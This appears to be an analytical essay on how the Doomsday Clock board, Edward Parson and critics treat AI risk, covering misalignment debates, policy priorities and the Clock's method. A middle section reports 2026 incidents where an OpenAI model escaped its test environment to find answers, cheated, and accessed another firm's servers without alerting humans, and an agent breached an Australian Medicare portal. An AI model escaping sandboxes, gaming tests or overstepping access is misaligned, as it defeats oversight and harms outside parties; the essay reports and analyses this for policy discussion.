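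Parson discussed geoengineering more recently, in the November 2025 interview with The Great Simplification. He rejected the idea that a country's attempt to cool the planet would resemble a military crisis. Cooling the Earth by half a degree would take one or two hundred modified aircraft spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere, at a cost of $10 billion to $20 billion a year. A country might need ten or twenty years to build up to this, and others would see it coming. More years would pass before the cooling stood out from normal variations in the weather, so governments would have time to talk. "Big stuff doesn't happen fast in this space," he said. He added that, according to climate models, no country could do much to keep the benefits for itself.

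He said this about geoengineering, and little of the reassurance applies to AI. A company can develop an AI system out of public view and put it to use without building a fleet of aircraft. It can also keep most of the benefits. In 2019, Parson and colleagues complained that the large platforms were doing so. The two technologies are also at different stages of Collingridge's problem. Nobody has yet deployed solar geoengineering on a global scale, and the fossil fuel companies that Parson fears will use it as an excuse to delay emission cuts had not taken it up by the time of the interview. Some of the world's richest companies were already backing AI when he began writing about it.

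## Where the board, Parson and their critics differ

Parson and the board mostly write about different dangers, so they rarely contradict each other. The sharper disagreements are between the board and outside critics, and among the board's members.

### Is AI a danger in itself?

In February 2026 Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, appeared on Doom Debates, a podcast about human extinction from AI. Its host, Liron Shapira, agreed that humanity had never been closer to ending itself, but thought the board was worrying about the wrong thing. His main fear is misalignment, in which an AI far more capable than people pursues goals that nobody intended, and nobody can switch it off. He asked why the board had never acknowledged this in its Clock statements.

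Shapira argued that a developer who loses control of a superhuman system can't undo the mistake, whereas countries have muddled through decades with nuclear weapons and better medicine may keep up with worse pathogens. He compared this loss of control to the Morris worm, a 1980s program that spread across much of the early internet because of a bug and that its author couldn't stop. He estimated a roughly 50% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050.

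Holz put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or 20%, with large uncertainty, and said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen after that. Shapira went on to describe the figure as the chance of AI killing everybody, which was not what Holz had been asked. Holz also said that the board does discuss misalignment and that it is one reason the statements call AI a growing concern, although "we may not explicitly list it". He guessed that later statements would be more specific.

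Holz said the board doesn't put rogue AI first because it mainly looks at what changed over the past year and tries not to make predictions. Assessing the risk of nuclear war requires no prediction about technology, because thousands of weapons exist and a few individuals can each order a launch that would end civilisation within an hour. History also gives some idea of the odds. Holz thought 50% would be an optimistic estimate of the chance of surviving the Cold War. He saw a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI. He also doubted that the dangers can be separated, and asked whether AI or nuclear weapons would be the cause if an AI system in nuclear command hallucinated and started a war.

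These are reasonable grounds for not ranking AI first, but they don't explain leaving misalignment out. Holz also said the board treats all its threats equally, but of the dangers listed in the opening paragraph of the 2026 statement, only AI is called a "potential threat".

His emphasis has varied. In July 2025, on More To The Story's *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?* (2025), he called an AI takeover a concern but "very extreme", and said the board had no consensus on AI. His main existential worry then was AI in the military. By September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026) ("Only 85 seconds from 'extinction'! Doomsday Clock expert warns"), he was calling AI an extremely urgent threat and comparing it to the power of the atom. He may have changed his mind, or the interviewers may have asked different questions.

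Other board members are further apart. Jon Wolfsthal praised Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Melanie Mitchell took the opposite side in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, before she joined the board. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, she and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it.

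Mitchell's doubts are partly about timing. In August 2024 she said that people could in principle build human-level intelligence, but "I think we're quite far away", according to Improve the News' *Melanie Mitchell*, a collection of her public remarks. In July 2023 she also called the claim of an existential threat "such an extreme" and warned that it could wipe out some of AI's potential benefits. She did accept that AI could do serious harm, for example by disrupting economies. Her point about timing is weaker now because AI has advanced very quickly since 2024. Her warning about lost benefits doesn't depend on timing, but it holds only if the danger is small, since a 10% chance of losing control would justify giving up many benefits.

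One can also take AI very seriously without expecting superintelligence. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argued that present systems could start one by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin is the board member. Holz told More To The Story that a US president would have seven to nine minutes to decide on a launch after an alert. That short deadline adds to the board's 2026 worry about heavy dependence on AI that its users can't inspect. The danger from present systems is the strongest argument for the board's approach, since it requires only weapons and software that already exist. It isn't an argument against Shapira, though, because AI could be dangerous in both ways.

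Parson's 2019 work doesn't settle the matter. He and his co-authors counted AI with aims of its own among the existential risks but left that risk to others. He wrote most about the danger of people using obedient AI to entrench their own power, which requires neither a rogue system nor a weapon.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2025 the board argued that AI can threaten people physically only through a device that changes the physical world or through human decisions. Two incidents in 2026 partly test this claim. Both involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

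Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, described one of them in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Tang wrote that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during an evaluation, looking for the answers, and gained unauthorised access to another AI firm's servers. The incident involved hundreds of agents working together, none of which alerted a human. OpenAI admitted in its report on the incident that there had been earlier cheating. The other incident was reported by Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). An OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

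Neither incident refutes the board's argument, because nobody was physically hurt, and anyone who wanted to hurt people with stolen health records would still have to act on them. But the incidents do weaken the most useful conclusion one could draw from it, that governments can contain the danger by controlling what people connect to AI. OpenAI's model connected itself to another company's servers without anyone at OpenAI deciding that it should. If agents can break into systems, they can reach devices their owners never gave them access to.

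Shapira's fears go well beyond this evidence. The model that cheated did so to get test answers, and nothing in either account suggests that an agent aimed to harm people, resisted being shut down or survived outside its developer's control. Still, the incidents are a problem for anyone who is relaxed about control. In the Toronto debate, LeCun answered that people will keep AI under control, according to an observer's summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. In at least these two cases a leading developer failed to do so, and in one of them the problem came to light only after an outside company was harmed.

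Better evidence would include full logs of such incidents and tests of whether more capable agents are easier or harder to stop. Mitchell's side would have a much stronger case if developers could reliably contain agents as the agents became more capable. Evidence of agents copying themselves elsewhere or working around a shutdown would support Shapira's view. We can't wait for conclusive proof because, as Holz pointed out, a civilisation can only be destroyed once.

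### What governments should do first

In 2026 the board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI. Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican that July demanded more. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported for the Bulletin that the participants warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged world leaders to halt both arms races.

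The case for starting with the military is that the worst outcome could come within minutes and that only a few governments need to agree, as they have before. Holz told Shapira that arms control helped reduce the world's stockpile from more than 70,000 nuclear weapons to about 13,000.

Holz also gave many of the reasons not to expect quick results. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and he said most people didn't even notice. He thinks a stable balance is harder among three rivals than between two, because each may want as many weapons as the other two combined. AI adds another difficulty, because inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to verify how much an officer relies on a model's advice. Talks on military AI, which may be the most urgent measure, may therefore also be the least likely to produce a verifiable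 agreement.

One argument for regulating developers is that both of the 2026 incidents involved a commercial company's agents, so limits on military AI would have prevented neither. Holz doubted that the heads of AI companies, who have the most to gain, should decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone. He mentioned New York's RAISE Act, similar efforts in California and European regulation as useful steps, but didn't think any one of them was a solution. In the biosecurity section of its 2026 statement, the Bulletin's board also called for government and industry to work together on measures against AI-made biological threats.

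Some of the pressure comes from inside the companies. According to Tang, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI may improve itself. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Competition weakens such promises, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead. Countries may have the same worry about regulating alone.

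For that reason Shapira wants governments to pause development of the most powerful systems, or at least to prepare for a pause. Holz said that a pause would probably be better for the world, but he wasn't sure it was "the place to put all our chips", given the money invested and the state of relations between governments. He preferred to plan for continued development as well, with regulation and much more safety research. Students in his laboratory are using AI tools to map the world's AI data centres. The map could help governments check that a pause was holding, but Holz noted that someone could also use it as a list of targets.

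Parson's 2019 and 2020 essays support a third priority, building institutions before powerful AI becomes entrenched. His measures included stronger antitrust enforcement, limits on companies' data and public investment in AI. He didn't compare them with military limits, so he can't be said to rank them first. The argument for starting early comes from Collingridge, who held that a technology becomes harder to redirect once companies and users depend on it. Antitrust law won't stop a mistaken launch, but it could help reduce a risk that talks on nuclear command won't prevent, that a few companies gain lasting political power.

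These priorities compete less than they seem to, since diplomats, safety regulators and antitrust lawyers can work at the same time, but they do compete for political attention. The evidence from 2026 makes a strong case for an early rule requiring developers to report serious incidents promptly. One country can adopt such a rule without waiting for its rivals, and under it the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach months sooner. The reports would also show how common such failures are, and so whether stricter rules or a pause are justified. Military talks would deserve more of the effort if the three powers showed that they could agree on limits and verify them. The case for Parson's priority would be stronger if there were evidence that AI companies were already using their wealth to block regulation.

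### Can one clock show the risk from AI?

The journalist James Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asked where the Clock's formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. He also objected to the scale, because the hands have never been more than 17 minutes from midnight. He likened this to rating risk from 1 to 100 and never going below 99. He argued that a permanent red alert is no alert at all, and that frightening people without giving them hope may discourage them from acting.

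People close to the Clock agree with part of this. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist whom Gizmodo identified as chair of the Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary". Holz told Shapira that groups of experts write papers on their own subjects, present them to the whole board and then reach a consensus, but that "there's no math involved".

A weaker complaint is that the Clock has missed real crises. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* points out that it stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and moved back to twelve in 1963. But the crisis was over in two weeks, and the Clock is meant to follow longer trends. It moved back in 1963 because a treaty had banned most nuclear tests.

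Mixing unlike dangers is a more serious problem, especially for AI. A nuclear war could happen today, climate change does its damage over decades, and nobody knows when or whether an AI might escape control. One number can't show which of these has changed. Nor could anyone work out Holz's own estimates from "85 seconds". He put the chance that civilisation ends, from any cause and over roughly a century, at perhaps 30% to 50%, and the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 at 10% to 20%.

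Holz would like to develop a "doomsday equation" that might one day inform the Clock's setting. He has found that the individual risks look manageable until he allows them to affect one another. In an invented example, nuclear war and a separate AI catastrophe each have a 10% chance of happening over some period. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If AI in command systems doubles the nuclear risk to 20%, the total becomes 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. Without AI the total would be 10%, so AI adds 18 percentage points, although a list of separate dangers would show its risk as only 10%. An equation would make the board's assumptions visible but wouldn't make them correct, because the inputs would still be judgments about events that have never happened.

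The Bulletin's main defence is that the Clock was never meant to measure anything so precisely. In the press release for the 2025 setting, Holz said the Clock's purpose was "to start a global conversation" about existential threats. He has also called it a symbol of hope, because the hands have moved back before. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* accepts that the setting is subjective and imprecise but argues that critics miss the point, since the Clock is a metaphor and not a risk assessment. Governments that want a risk assessment can carry out a formal national one or consult the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of about 1,500 experts.

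This is a good argument for having a Clock, but a poor one for using it to inform people about AI. A symbol can make people ask what is wrong, but they have to find the answer in the statement, which doesn't mention misalignment. The board would also have little room left on the Clock to show a rapid increase in the danger from AI. An interviewee in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* feared that "the metric loses its power" so close to midnight, and asked what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

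The board could fix part of this without changing the Clock, by publishing a separate judgment on each threat and saying how much its members disagree. Researchers could test whether the symbol works by asking people, before and after a January announcement, what they know about the risks from AI and whether they have done anything about them, such as contacting a representative. If the answers hardly changed, or if people mostly felt helpless, the results would favor Ball's side of the argument.
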